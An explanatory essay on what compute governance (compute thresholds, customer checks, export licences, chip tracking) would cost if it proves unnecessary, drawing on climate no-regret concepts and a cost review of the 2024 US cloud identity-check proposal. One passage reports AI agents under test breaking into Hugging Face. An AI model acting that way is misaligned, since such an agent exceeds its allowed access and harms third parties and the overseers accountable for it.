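# What compute governance costs if it proves unnecessary

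## What is compute governance, and what is its insurance premium?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on, the data centres that house them, and the amount of calculation they perform. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Governments already do some of this. The United States licenses exports of advanced AI chips, the European Union attaches extra legal duties to models trained with very large amounts of compute, and as of December 2026 Congress is close to passing a bill that would require chipmakers to track their products abroad.

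Supporters often defend such rules as insurance. The rules would make it possible to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, and would let a government stop someone from misusing AI. The premium of compute governance is the expense and harm it causes even if the danger never appears: compliance work, lost chip sales, friction with partner states, slower research, lost privacy, advantages for big firms, and some lost credibility for those who urged the rules.

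### Why regulators act on computing power

Developers build a large AI model by running a training program over an enormous body of data on thousands of specialised chips at once. They measure the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. More training compute fairly reliably lowers a model's prediction error. It also tends to improve the model's practical abilities, though less smoothly.

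*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute. AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and the first two can be copied very easily. Once an algorithm is public, nobody can withdraw it; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. By contrast, only one user at a time can use a given share of a chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can switch it off. Chips can also be counted and their specifications measured, and large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Few firms make these chips. When the paper was written, one Taiwanese company (TSMC) manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the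 Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

Improving algorithms weaken the case for compute governance as insurance. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training compute about every nine months. Over three years that makes four doublings, so a developer could match an old result with a sixteenth of the compute. A rule with a fixed compute threshold therefore covers less and less of the danger while its costs continue. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models could be dangerous even without much compute.

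### The four instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as reporting it to a regulator, testing it for dangerous capabilities and monitoring incidents. Crossing the threshold marks a model for closer scrutiny but doesn't show that it is dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first threshold, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has a threshold that is now in force. California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025.

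Most people who use AI chips rent them. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires the supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer, much as banks must do with depositors. The main American version came with the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies, which pushes foreign data centres to find out who their customers are. Its legal footing is uncertain because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. BIS had backed a bill to change that, but it never became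 law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Export licences are the broadest instrument in force. A seller needs permission from BIS before it ships advanced chips to certain places or buyers. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), licensing already covered about 40 countries before November, along with any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide three-tier scheme that BIS never enforced. Two further measures were still bills on 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's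 Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment that Dutch and Japanese firms sell to China.

Chip tracking, or location verification, means establishing which country a chip is in after it is sold. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require it for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the draft: inspections of the facility, attestations by the company, or a signal from the chip itself. The Act is not yet law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips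 must run software that can show American auditors where the processors are.

### The insurance argument

Suppose a government decides in 2029 that AI training must slow down. It would need to know who holds the chips and have a way to check what those holders are doing with them. Registries, inspectors and tamper-resistant signals take time to set up. The committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement for chip tracking alone. A government that waits for proof of danger may therefore be unable to enforce a slowdown when it wants one. The argument for compute governance is that governments should build these systems early and accept that they may never be used.

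That is close to what more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for in the summer of 2026. Their open letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), called for tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A tool for slowing down is an option that its holder need never use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also separates preparing to slow down from slowing down. AI companies would first disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, research on new capabilities and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They would shift compute away from capabilities research only after that. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own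 development, by a year, which they think would most likely be too little.

In a plan like this, the premium includes the disclosure and the auditing but not the slowdown. The slowdown is more like a claim filed after a fire, and it wouldn't happen if compute governance proved unnecessary. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an article by two Berkeley professors in Nautilus, explains a far more drastic scheme in which manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training new models for perhaps ten years. That stop wouldn't be part of the premium either. Compute governance makes such a stop easier to impose, which is a serious objection to it, but the cost of a stop imposed for good reason should not be counted as a cost of being ready for one.

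The word "insurance" is misleading in one respect, because compute rules, if they work, make a loss less likely or smaller but don't compensate anyone for it. That makes them more like a sprinkler system than a fire insurance policy, which pays out after a fire but doesn't change the chance of one.

### The benign world

To estimate the premium, we have to imagine a benign world, in which no AI slowdown is needed and no misuse crisis occurs *even without compute governance*. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that a country was in that world. Suppose two countries both require checks on customers who rent AI chips, and both reach 2040 without a disaster. In the first, nobody ever tried to do anything terrible with rented chips, so the checks were unnecessary. In the second, a group planned to train a model for cyberattacks but gave up when it learned that it would have to reveal its owners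 to get the computing power. The checks were useful there, but the two countries' records look the same because the group never applied.

Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of whether compute governance was wasteful or successful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", in an essay discussed in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If he is right, precaution will have contributed to many good outcomes, but by an unknown amount. For example, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. If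 the model turns out to be harmless, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the delay mattered.

The benign world is an assumption used to work out what the rules cost if they add no safety, not a forecast. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents, which were being tested. Nautilus describes how this and similar incidents set off calls from AI companies in the autumn to slow down, which the American and Chinese governments have so far declined to turn into regulation. Such incidents should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that the actual world is benign, but they don't change the size of the premium if it is. They are also weak evidence for the particular rules now in force, since licensing chip shipments to Malaysia does nothing to restrain an American developer testing agents at home.

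### Counting the bill

The premium includes only the costs that people would not have paid anyway. Nvidia introduced its new tracking requirement before any law demanded it, but the cost may still belong partly to the Chip Security Act. Nvidia announced the requirement in the week when congressional leaders were deciding the Act's fate, and a firm that expects a mandate may comply early. Estimating the premium therefore means comparing actual costs with those in a world where nobody had proposed the rule, and parts of that comparison are guesswork.

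Estimates of what compute governance costs should separate deadweight costs from transfers. If a lawyer spends a week tracing who owns a data centre's customers, that week of work is lost to society. But if a Chinese buyer switches from Nvidia to a domestic chipmaker, Nvidia's lost profit is partly another firm's gain. The deadweight cost is only the buyer's worse or more expensive chips and any waste in making them. An American official will reasonably care about all of Nvidia's loss, so the national cost can be much larger than the global one. An estimate should make clear whether it is national or global.

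One-off and recurring costs also need different treatment, because a small recurring cost can add up to more than a large initial one. Writing location software is mostly a one-off expense, but suppliers must file monthly reports with BIS on certain shipments to the five added countries for as long as the rule lasts. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a cost of $1 million a year forever has a present value of $20 million.

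The last question is whether repealing the rule would end the cost. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the prospective licence paperwork went away, but a foreign customer who had meanwhile committed to another country's chips might not come back. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute governance. An irreversible cost deserves more weight than a reversible one of the same size, because if the rule proves unnecessary, people will eventually notice and try to repeal it, which would end only the reversible cost.

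### How much of the bill belongs to safety?

The largest uncertainty is how much of the cost to attribute to AI safety. Most of the expensive rules exist because of rivalry with China. Bureau of Industry and Security officials said the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to deny China chips "critical for military advantage". The summary of the November rule, in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives national security and foreign policy as its grounds and mentions neither accidents nor a slowdown. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes all three pending bills as aimed at China. Charging the full cost of these measures to AI safety would therefore overstate the insurance premium.

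Charging nothing would be too kind, though. The motives overlap: the same tracking signal that exposes a smuggler could later help to verify a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues, whose concern is human extinction, count it in favour of slowing American AI companies that China's would slow down as well. The sensible course is to pick a share and state it openly. In symbols, the premium is

$$P = \sum_i s_i\,(C_i - B_i)$$

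where $C_i$ is the cost that people bear with rule $i$ in place, $B_i$ is what they would have borne without it, and $s_i$ is the share of the rule, between 0 and 1, that one puts down to safety.

In a hypothetical example, an export-control rule costs $1 billion a year. Firms would have spent $200 million of that anyway, so the rule adds $800 million. A reporting law for very large models, which legislators passed purely for safety, costs $50 million, all of it additional.

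| Safety share of the export rule | Charge for the export rule (million dollars a year) | Charge for the reporting law | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 100% | 800 | 50 | 850 |

The premium varies seventeenfold while every underlying cost stays the same, so two people who agree on all the facts about chip sales and compliance hours could still disagree about whether the insurance is cheap.

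One way to choose the share of a rule's cost to attribute to AI safety is to ask whether officials would have adopted the rule without that concern. They very probably would have adopted export licences and the customer checks in the remote-access rule, and probably chip tracking too. A tenth seems a fair working figure for all three, with 100 per cent as a stress test. Compute thresholds with reporting duties have little to do with China, so their whole cost should be attributed to safety. Nobody has measured these shares, and a reader who prefers a quarter to a tenth can use that instead.

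Whatever share of a policy's cost is attributed to safety, the same share must apply to its benefits. An advocate who says Congress would have passed the Chip Security Act over China anyway, and therefore counts almost none of its cost in the safety premium, cannot then count the whole tracking network as a benefit of that premium.

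## When does a precaution count as no-regret?

In climate policy, a *no-regret measure* is one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the feared danger never comes. For example, a household that insulates its roof out of worry about climate change gains even if the climate never changes, as long as it saves more on heating than the work cost. A compute rule that met this definition would have no premium.

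In the 1990s, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defined a no-regrets way of cutting emissions as one whose other benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, equalled or exceeded its cost to society. The IPCC called these "measures worth doing anyway". The definition leaves out the benefit of slowing climate change, which is usually what a measure's supporters care about most. For compute governance, the same test leaves out every slowdown that the rules would make possible and every attack that they would prevent.

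A no-regret claim has to count both the good and the bad side effects of a precaution. Alfredsson explains in *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy* that the IPCC once had separate terms for the good side effects of climate policy and those of policy in general, but since 2018 has called both "co-benefits". The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* also defines the opposite, an "adverse side-effect", as harm that a measure aimed at one objective does to another.

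Heltberg, Siegel and Jorgensen (2009), in *Addressing Human Vulnerability to Climate Change*, applied the term to protecting households from a changing climate, and their test is stricter. A no-regrets measure must bring net social benefits "under all future scenarios", not only the one in which nothing happens. A sea wall might bring net benefits at today's sea level but trap floodwater if rainfall became much heavier. It would pass the IPCC's test but fail this one. A chip rule could fail the same way if it brought net benefits in quiet times but damaged relations with China so badly that the two governments couldn't negotiate in a crisis.

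### Greenhouse insurance

Deep emission cuts were harder to justify as no-regret, because they could easily cost more than their side benefits were worth. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) instead defended precaution as insurance. They treated the cost of limiting emissions as the premium, and asked how much damage the cuts would avert and at what price. They used models of energy technology and the economy, along with formal decision theory, to look for the cheapest combination of cutting emissions, developing new technology and settling the scientific uncertainty, and concluded that cutting emissions was not the only sensible response.

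A measure that has to be defended as "insurance" therefore usually doesn't qualify as "no-regret". Someone who pays $500 a year for fire insurance and never has a fire is $500 a year worse off, though buying the policy may have been wise, depending on how likely a fire was.

That dependence on probability makes precautions hard to evaluate in practice. In a World Bank paper, *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) estimated the benefit of a system costing about $20 billion that would protect New Orleans from the strongest class of hurricane. They first assumed, among other things, a 1-in-500 chance of such a hurricane each year. The expected benefit was $1.3 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent and $6 billion at 3 per cent, far below the cost. They then allowed for a fivefold increase in flood risk from climate change and sinking land,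 a fuller estimate of the damage, side effects, and the effect of floods on people who are already poor. The benefit could now be anything from $0.6 billion to $140 billion. Each assumption was defensible, but whether the project was worth building depended on which ones they chose. A true no-regret measure is attractive because it pays for itself even without a hurricane, so nobody needs to agree on how likely hurricanes are.

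### Hallegatte's five strategies

Stéphane Hallegatte, the economist who led that work, had earlier listed five ways to plan when forecasts are unreliable, including no-regret measures, in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008). His standard example of a no-regret measure is a water company repairing its leaking pipes, which is almost always a good investment whatever the weather.

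Another way is to prefer choices that can be undone. A city that bans building on land that might flood can quickly lift the ban if the land turns out to be safe. If it allows building and the land turns out to be dangerous, it must either move people out or protect them from floods, and both are expensive. The ban still has a drawback, because while it lasts it blocks developments that would have been worth having.

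Planners can also add a safety margin while it is cheap. Copenhagen's water managers design drains for 70 per cent more runoff than the city has now, to allow for population growth and heavier rain. The extra capacity adds little to the cost of a new drain, but enlarging an existing one is difficult and expensive.

The remaining two strategies are "soft" measures and shorter time horizons. In *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, Hallegatte (2010) prefers early warning, evacuation and insurance to sea walls and dikes, because a city can revise a warning system every year but can't do the same with a dike. Shortening the horizon means building things that won't last long enough for the forecast to matter much. In a district that may become prone to flooding, cheap, short-lived houses can make more sense than good ones built to last a century.

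Most of these strategies accept some loss if the fear proves wrong and try to keep it small. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* calls an option "low-regret" if it costs so little that nobody would much mind having paid for it unnecessarily. ECONADAPT's *Policy report on costs and benefits of adaptation* (2015) found that recent studies put more emphasis on early low-regret options, including "capacity building", such as training staff and setting up institutions. Much of compute governance is also capacity building.

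Whether a cost is low depends on what it is compared with. Under a stricter definition, a *low-regret measure* is one whose net cost in the benign world is small compared with the loss it could prevent.

### Regret as a number

"Regret" also has a technical meaning, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice one could have made, given what actually happened. If $L(a,s)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the world is in state $s$, the regret is

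$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_{a'} L(a',s)$$

Savage's *minimax regret* rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion, and a crisis would cost $100 billion without it and $40 billion with it. The lower half of the table adds a side benefit of $3 billion, which the precaution brings whether or not a crisis comes.

| Choice | Loss in benign world | Loss in crisis | Regret in benign world | Regret in crisis |
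|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Don't act | 0 | 100 | 0 | 58 |
| Act, with side benefit of 3 | −1 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't act, forgoing that side benefit | 0 | 100 | 1 | 61 |

Without the side benefit, the largest regret from acting is 2 and the largest from not acting is 58, so acting is the minimax-regret choice. The precaution is low-regret rather than no-regret, because it wastes 2 in the benign world, which is small compared with the 60 it would save in a crisis. With the side benefit, acting is better in both worlds, so the precaution is no-regret.

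Minimax regret does not depend on how likely the crisis is. If the precaution cost 29 instead of 2, the largest regret would be 29 from acting and 31 from not acting, so someone following the rule would still act, even if the chance of a crisis were one in a million. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability would pay 2 only if the chance of a crisis were above about 3.3 per cent, and 29 only if it were above about 48 per cent.

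The low-regret label has a similar weakness: the worse the imagined catastrophe, the more expensive the measures that can pass as low-regret, even if the catastrophe is very improbable. A cost of 2 looks small beside a preventable loss of 60, but so does a cost of 200 beside a loss of 10,000. The label is therefore of little use without a rough probability. The probability doesn't matter for a no-regret measure, which is why the side benefit of 3 is so important to the argument.

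### Three objections

Hallegatte asks why measures that pay for themselves have not already been taken. His example is Mumbai, where better flood protection could bring losses below their present level, before accounting for climate change. He asks whether the reason is that capital markets work badly, that the people at risk have little political or economic weight, or that responsibility is split between too many institutions.

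Those are good answers when the people who would benefit can't organise or can't pay, as when the residents of a slum can't borrow the money for a city drain. They are weaker when one company would bear the cost and collect the gain. If tracking its chips would save a chipmaker more in theft and fraud than the tracking costs, it doesn't need a law to make it start. Someone who calls a tracking mandate no-regret should therefore be able to name what stops chipmakers from tracking voluntarily, such as the gain going mostly to other people.

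When a measure looks no-regret but nobody has taken it, it often isn't worthwhile once all the costs are counted. Repairing a leak means closing a road and takes engineers away from other work. Hallegatte notes that stricter building standards in Paris would cut energy use and make heat waves less dangerous, but would also raise construction costs and rents, shrink homes and make it harder for people on modest incomes to find housing. No-regret measures can still exist, but a measure whose estimated benefits only slightly exceed its costs probably isn't one. People tend to overlook costs that are harder to see than a contractor's bill, such as staff time, delay and projects they never started.

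People may also use the label "no-regret" to avoid weighing costs at all. Barraqué and Tassin (2015), in *Adaptation to water related climate change in cities*, report that adaptation measures in city water systems are "in most cases" no-regret, and that cost studies often mention uncertainty but rarely include it in their final figures. Both could be true, because cities already have leaking pipes and overloaded drains that are well worth fixing. But when a field calls most of its measures no-regret and seldom tests how robust its cost estimates are, some of those measures probably don't deserve the label. The remedy is to estimate a precaution's net cost if the risk never materializes, and to state whose costs the estimate includes.

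### Option value

Even a measure with no immediate benefit can be worth paying for if it keeps a choice open. A government might buy a plot of land and leave it empty, because it may need the site later and couldn't get it back once someone had built there. What it is worth to keep such a choice open is the measure's *option value*. Hallegatte and colleagues add it to the usual calculation:

$$\text{extended value} = \text{expected net value} + (\text{options created} - \text{options destroyed})$$

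The precaution in the earlier example, which costs 2 and saves 60 in a crisis, could be a chip registry that a government could use to enforce a slowdown. If the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, the registry saves 6 on average. After subtracting its cost, the government is 4 ahead on average.

In the benign world, the government never uses the registry to slow AI development, so the option to do so turns out to have been worth nothing. Option value can justify the cost of the registry in advance, but it doesn't offset that cost in the benign world. The no-regret test assumes that no crisis occurs, so the value of being ready for one can't turn a low-regret measure into a no-regret one.

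Rules can create options, but a rule that is hard to repeal removes the option of doing without it. Waiting also has value if a government will soon know more. Hallegatte's Paris example shows the consequences of preparing too much or too little. Planners choose a strategy in 2010 and learn in 2025 whether the city's future climate will resemble that of Bordeaux or that of Cordoba, in southern Spain. If they prepare for Cordoba and get Bordeaux, they have wasted some investment. If they prepare for Bordeaux and get Cordoba, residents install air conditioning everywhere, the city pays for large retrofits, and it is stuck with a design that no longer suits it.

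The waste in the first case ends in 2025 because the planners learn that they were wrong. Hallegatte and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis only where people can expect some of the uncertainty to be resolved over time. That is doubtful for compute governance. Years without a disaster are weak evidence of whether the rules were needed, so a government may never learn when it can stop paying for them.

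### What AI writers mean by it

The closest use of the label in AI policy is in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the economics blog Noahpinion. The lead writers are at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They fear that AI systems may soon automate AI research, but they aren't certain, so they ask that any measure "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if that danger proves unlikely. A measure with clear benefits might be no-regret, but one that merely has low costs is at best low-regret. They include both kinds in their list without saying which is which.

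The list includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, mandatory location verification and a government registry of AI chips. Fist and colleagues give costs for some of their other proposals, such as at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. They give no cost for the chip measures, so a reader can't check whether those meet the standard. They do claim side benefits: a longer American lead over China and, if tracking makes smuggling harder, more exports to friendly countries. The longer lead belongs mainly in a national estimate rather than a global one.

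Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue from option value that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. They call such policies "win-win" and the burden on companies "negligible". They concede that the policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off and that taxpayers would bear the cost, but they would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted. This is a reasonable argument for insurance if the probabilities are anywhere near right, but they don't claim that the measures would pay for themselves. Because they think the stakes are so high, they would let governments spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping options open, which shows that a low-regret test does little to restrain someone who is worried about a large enough loss.

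One of Winter and Bullock's examples is a reporting rule for the largest models that the Biden administration proposed but never finalised. They put its total burden at about five companies each sending the government one email every few months. But each email would have had to contain the results of safety tests and a description of how the company protects its models from theft, so the burden is that small only if the companies do this work anyway.

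Other writers prefer the word "robust". CFG's *AI preparedness* selects twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five of its scenarios for the future of AI. But a robust option can still carry some regret. In an illustration by Hallegatte and colleagues, a plan with one medium-sized dam scores best if the climate stays as it was, but does harm if rainfall becomes much heavier. A plan with a small dam and careful forest management is more robust because it does reasonably well in every scenario. If the climate stays as it was, though, a government that chose the second plan would have done better with the first.

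### What carries over to compute

Climate planners can find no-regret measures fairly easily because much of the harm they prepare for already happens. Pipes leak and rivers flood today, so a measure can pay for itself by reducing those losses. A duty to report on large AI models is harder to justify this way, because if the models are harmless, officials may learn little that they need to know from the reports.

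There could be exceptions. Hallegatte points out that the weather data behind an early-warning system also helps businesses plan production, so the system can earn money in years without a disaster. Data on chips and their owners might also have other uses, such as catching smugglers. Those would count as side benefits if they are worth more than a little, but each use needs its own evidence.

The Copenhagen drains are a better model for some of the hardware. Adding a secure location signal while engineers are designing a chip is likely to cost much less than fitting one to chips already in data centres around the world. Chips also become obsolete within years, whereas Hallegatte and colleagues give dams and reservoirs a life of 30 to 200 years. If the signal proves pointless, designers can leave it out of the next generation. The short life of chips also slightly weakens the case for hurrying,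 since a government that forgot to ask for the signal could get it in the next generation, though it would have to do without the signal until then.

Reversibility applies less well to compute governance, since customers lost to an export rule may not return after its repeal. Chip controls also change the behaviour of the people they are aimed at, unlike a sea wall, which doesn't affect the sea level. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have a reason to buy Chinese ones, and their orders help Chinese chipmakers improve. The cost to American firms could therefore keep growing for years while the rule became less effective.

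## What do customer checks cost cloud providers?

Customer checks are one of the few parts of compute governance for which a government has published a detailed cost estimate. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting out of processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carried out two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly switch to others. The second, from October 2023, also addressed the risk that foreigners would rent American computing power to train AI models that could help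 with such attacks.

The proposed rule would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the customer's identity, before opening an account. For a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model of the kind that raised concern, the provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. A violation could have brought a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

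### The government's estimate

The US Department of Commerce estimated that its rule would cover between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low estimate includes only a core group of providers that sell directly to customers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the department thought that most of them don't resell cloud services. About 99 per cent of those 1,812 resellers are small businesses.

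Commerce then worked out how many hours each duty would take. It doubled the average wage to cover benefits and overheads, which put a manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157.

Learning about the rule would take a manager two hours and a lawyer ten, and cost each firm $1,806. Writing an identification programme would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440. Both are one-off costs. Each firm would then check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at 20 minutes each. It would also have to update its programme as threats and its own business changed. Commerce assumed one update a year in its low case and three in its high case, at $4,872 to $13,208 per update. Certifying each year that the programme met the rule would take up to 24 hours of a manager's time and five of a lawyer's.

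Two more duties applied only to providers with foreign resellers, which Commerce guessed were between a quarter and three-quarters of all providers. Each would spend three weeks of a manager's time teaching its resellers what to do, then up to 80 hours a year passing on the resellers' paperwork and reporting AI training by foreign customers.

| Duty | Low estimate ($ a year) | High estimate ($ a year) |
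|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 3,004 | 397,308 |
| Writing the programme | 25,122 | 2,307,484 |
| Running it (the identity checks) | 77,880 | 71,532,780 |
| Updating it | 97,440 | 72,789,288 |
| Yearly certificate | 34,580 | 6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers | 13,082 | 2,883,744 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | 25,525 | 15,155,250 |
| Total | 276,633 | 171,710,283 |

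These figures spread the one-off costs over ten years at a discount rate of 7 per cent. At 3 per cent the totals are $270,672 and $170,901,923, which is almost the same, because nearly all of the cost recurs every year. (The range in the proposal's text, $270,672 to $171.7 million, takes its bottom from one calculation and its top from the other.)

The high total is about 620 times the low one, mostly because it covers more firms. In the low case, 20 firms pay for a programme, since Commerce assumed that a fifth of the 25 already had one. In the high case, 1,837 firms do, which is 92 times as many, while the cost per firm rises only about sevenfold, from $14,000 to $93,000. Updating the programmes costs slightly more than all the identity checks in the high case, so well over half of the bill would remain even if the checks were free.

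Commerce gave no central estimate, but its count of paperwork hours comes close to one because it uses numbers of firms midway between its two cases. The hours total about 457,000, including the initial set-up, and would cost some $54 million at the manager's rate. Commerce put the cost to the government at $409,200, roughly the cost of two full-time officials. That looks low, because the workload it described, 500 notifications that each take two officials ten hours, would cost about $1 million at the hourly rate it used.

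The estimate is national rather than global because it leaves out foreign resellers' own compliance costs. It also leaves out new software, customers' time and any business providers would lose. Commerce lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The duty to report AI training lost its basis when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order. The identity checks rested on a January 2021 order, which Trump had signed the day before his first term ended. Providers paid almost none of the cost of compliance, though people spent time reading the proposal and arguing about it. The proposal is useful here as evidence of what a broad scheme would cost.

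### The comparison with banks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, told Commerce that its estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per customer review was far too low. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. A single customer review cost those banks between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days.

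The Commerce Department's table on running the programme lists 0.3 hours per account, but its totals match only if each account takes 0.33 hours, which costs $38.94 at $118 an hour.

The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking most cloud accounts. The 20 minutes is working time, but the 31 to 210 days must be calendar time, because 210 days of work on one file would cost far more than $4,500. The survey also suggests that these customers were difficult to check. Almost all of the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working on reviews, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even a team of 500 doing 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 20 hours on each. Banks probably spend that long on companies with subsidiaries in several countries rather than on students opening current accounts.

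Banks also look for money laundering, and they can see the transactions themselves. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, points out that cloud providers generally can't see what their customers are doing. ITIF used this to argue that bank-style reports on suspicious customers would be less useful in the cloud. It is also a reason to expect cloud checks to be cheaper, since providers have less to review.

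Even so, $39 is probably too low an estimate for checking business customers. Twenty minutes may be enough to compare a passport with a photograph, but not to find out who owns a quarter of a private company through two holding companies. The Coalition says that providers rarely ask about owners now, that the information is often confidential, and that the proposal would have required providers to keep it up to date.

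Commerce's estimate of the number of accounts is even weaker. It assumed each firm would have at most 1,000 new accounts to check, though Commerce itself says four large providers dominate the market, and they surely open far more. It also counted only foreign customers. The Coalition and ITIF object that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, because a foreign hacker would claim to be American. The proposal supports this objection, since it required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person.

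The Coalition also disputes the number of firms. It argues that Commerce should have used the census category for hosting and data processing, which has more than 17,000 firms, instead of the one for telecommunications resellers. At Commerce's high rate of $93,000 per firm, 17,000 firms would pay about $1.6 billion a year. But this is a very loose upper limit, as Commerce's was, because many companies that process data don't rent out computing infrastructure. The Coalition blames the definition of IaaS, which depended on whether customers could run software that was "not predefined" but didn't explain what that meant. It warns that the rule might reach any website with a comment box, which is hard to take seriously. The Coalition has a stronger complaint about content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, because Commerce expressly included them.

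One Coalition member estimated that setting up a programme would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million, about a hundred times Commerce's estimate of $9,440. Commerce's estimate covered a manager's time to write the programme but no changes to the sign-up system. If all 1,837 firms spent $1 million, the cost would be about $260 million a year over ten years, more than Commerce's entire high estimate. Many wouldn't need to spend that much, because the proposal let a reseller adopt its supplier's programme. Commerce assumed that no reseller would do so, which overstated costs.

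Commerce was similarly optimistic about the AI reports, estimating that reporting a training run would take 20 minutes on average. The report had to give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the security policy for the finished model and any serious thefts or leaks in the previous four years. A provider that only rents out machines knows few of these things and would have to ask the customer. The Coalition adds that providers cannot tell whether a customer is training an AI model at all. It suggested letting them rely on the customer's declaration, which would cost little but would identify only customers who answer honestly.

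A fair guess is that a scheme as broad as the 2024 proposal would cost a few hundred million dollars a year. The Commerce Department's high case involves about 1.84 million checks. At bank rates, those checks alone would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion, but that would mean checking every hobbyist who rents a server as thoroughly as a bank checks a multinational.

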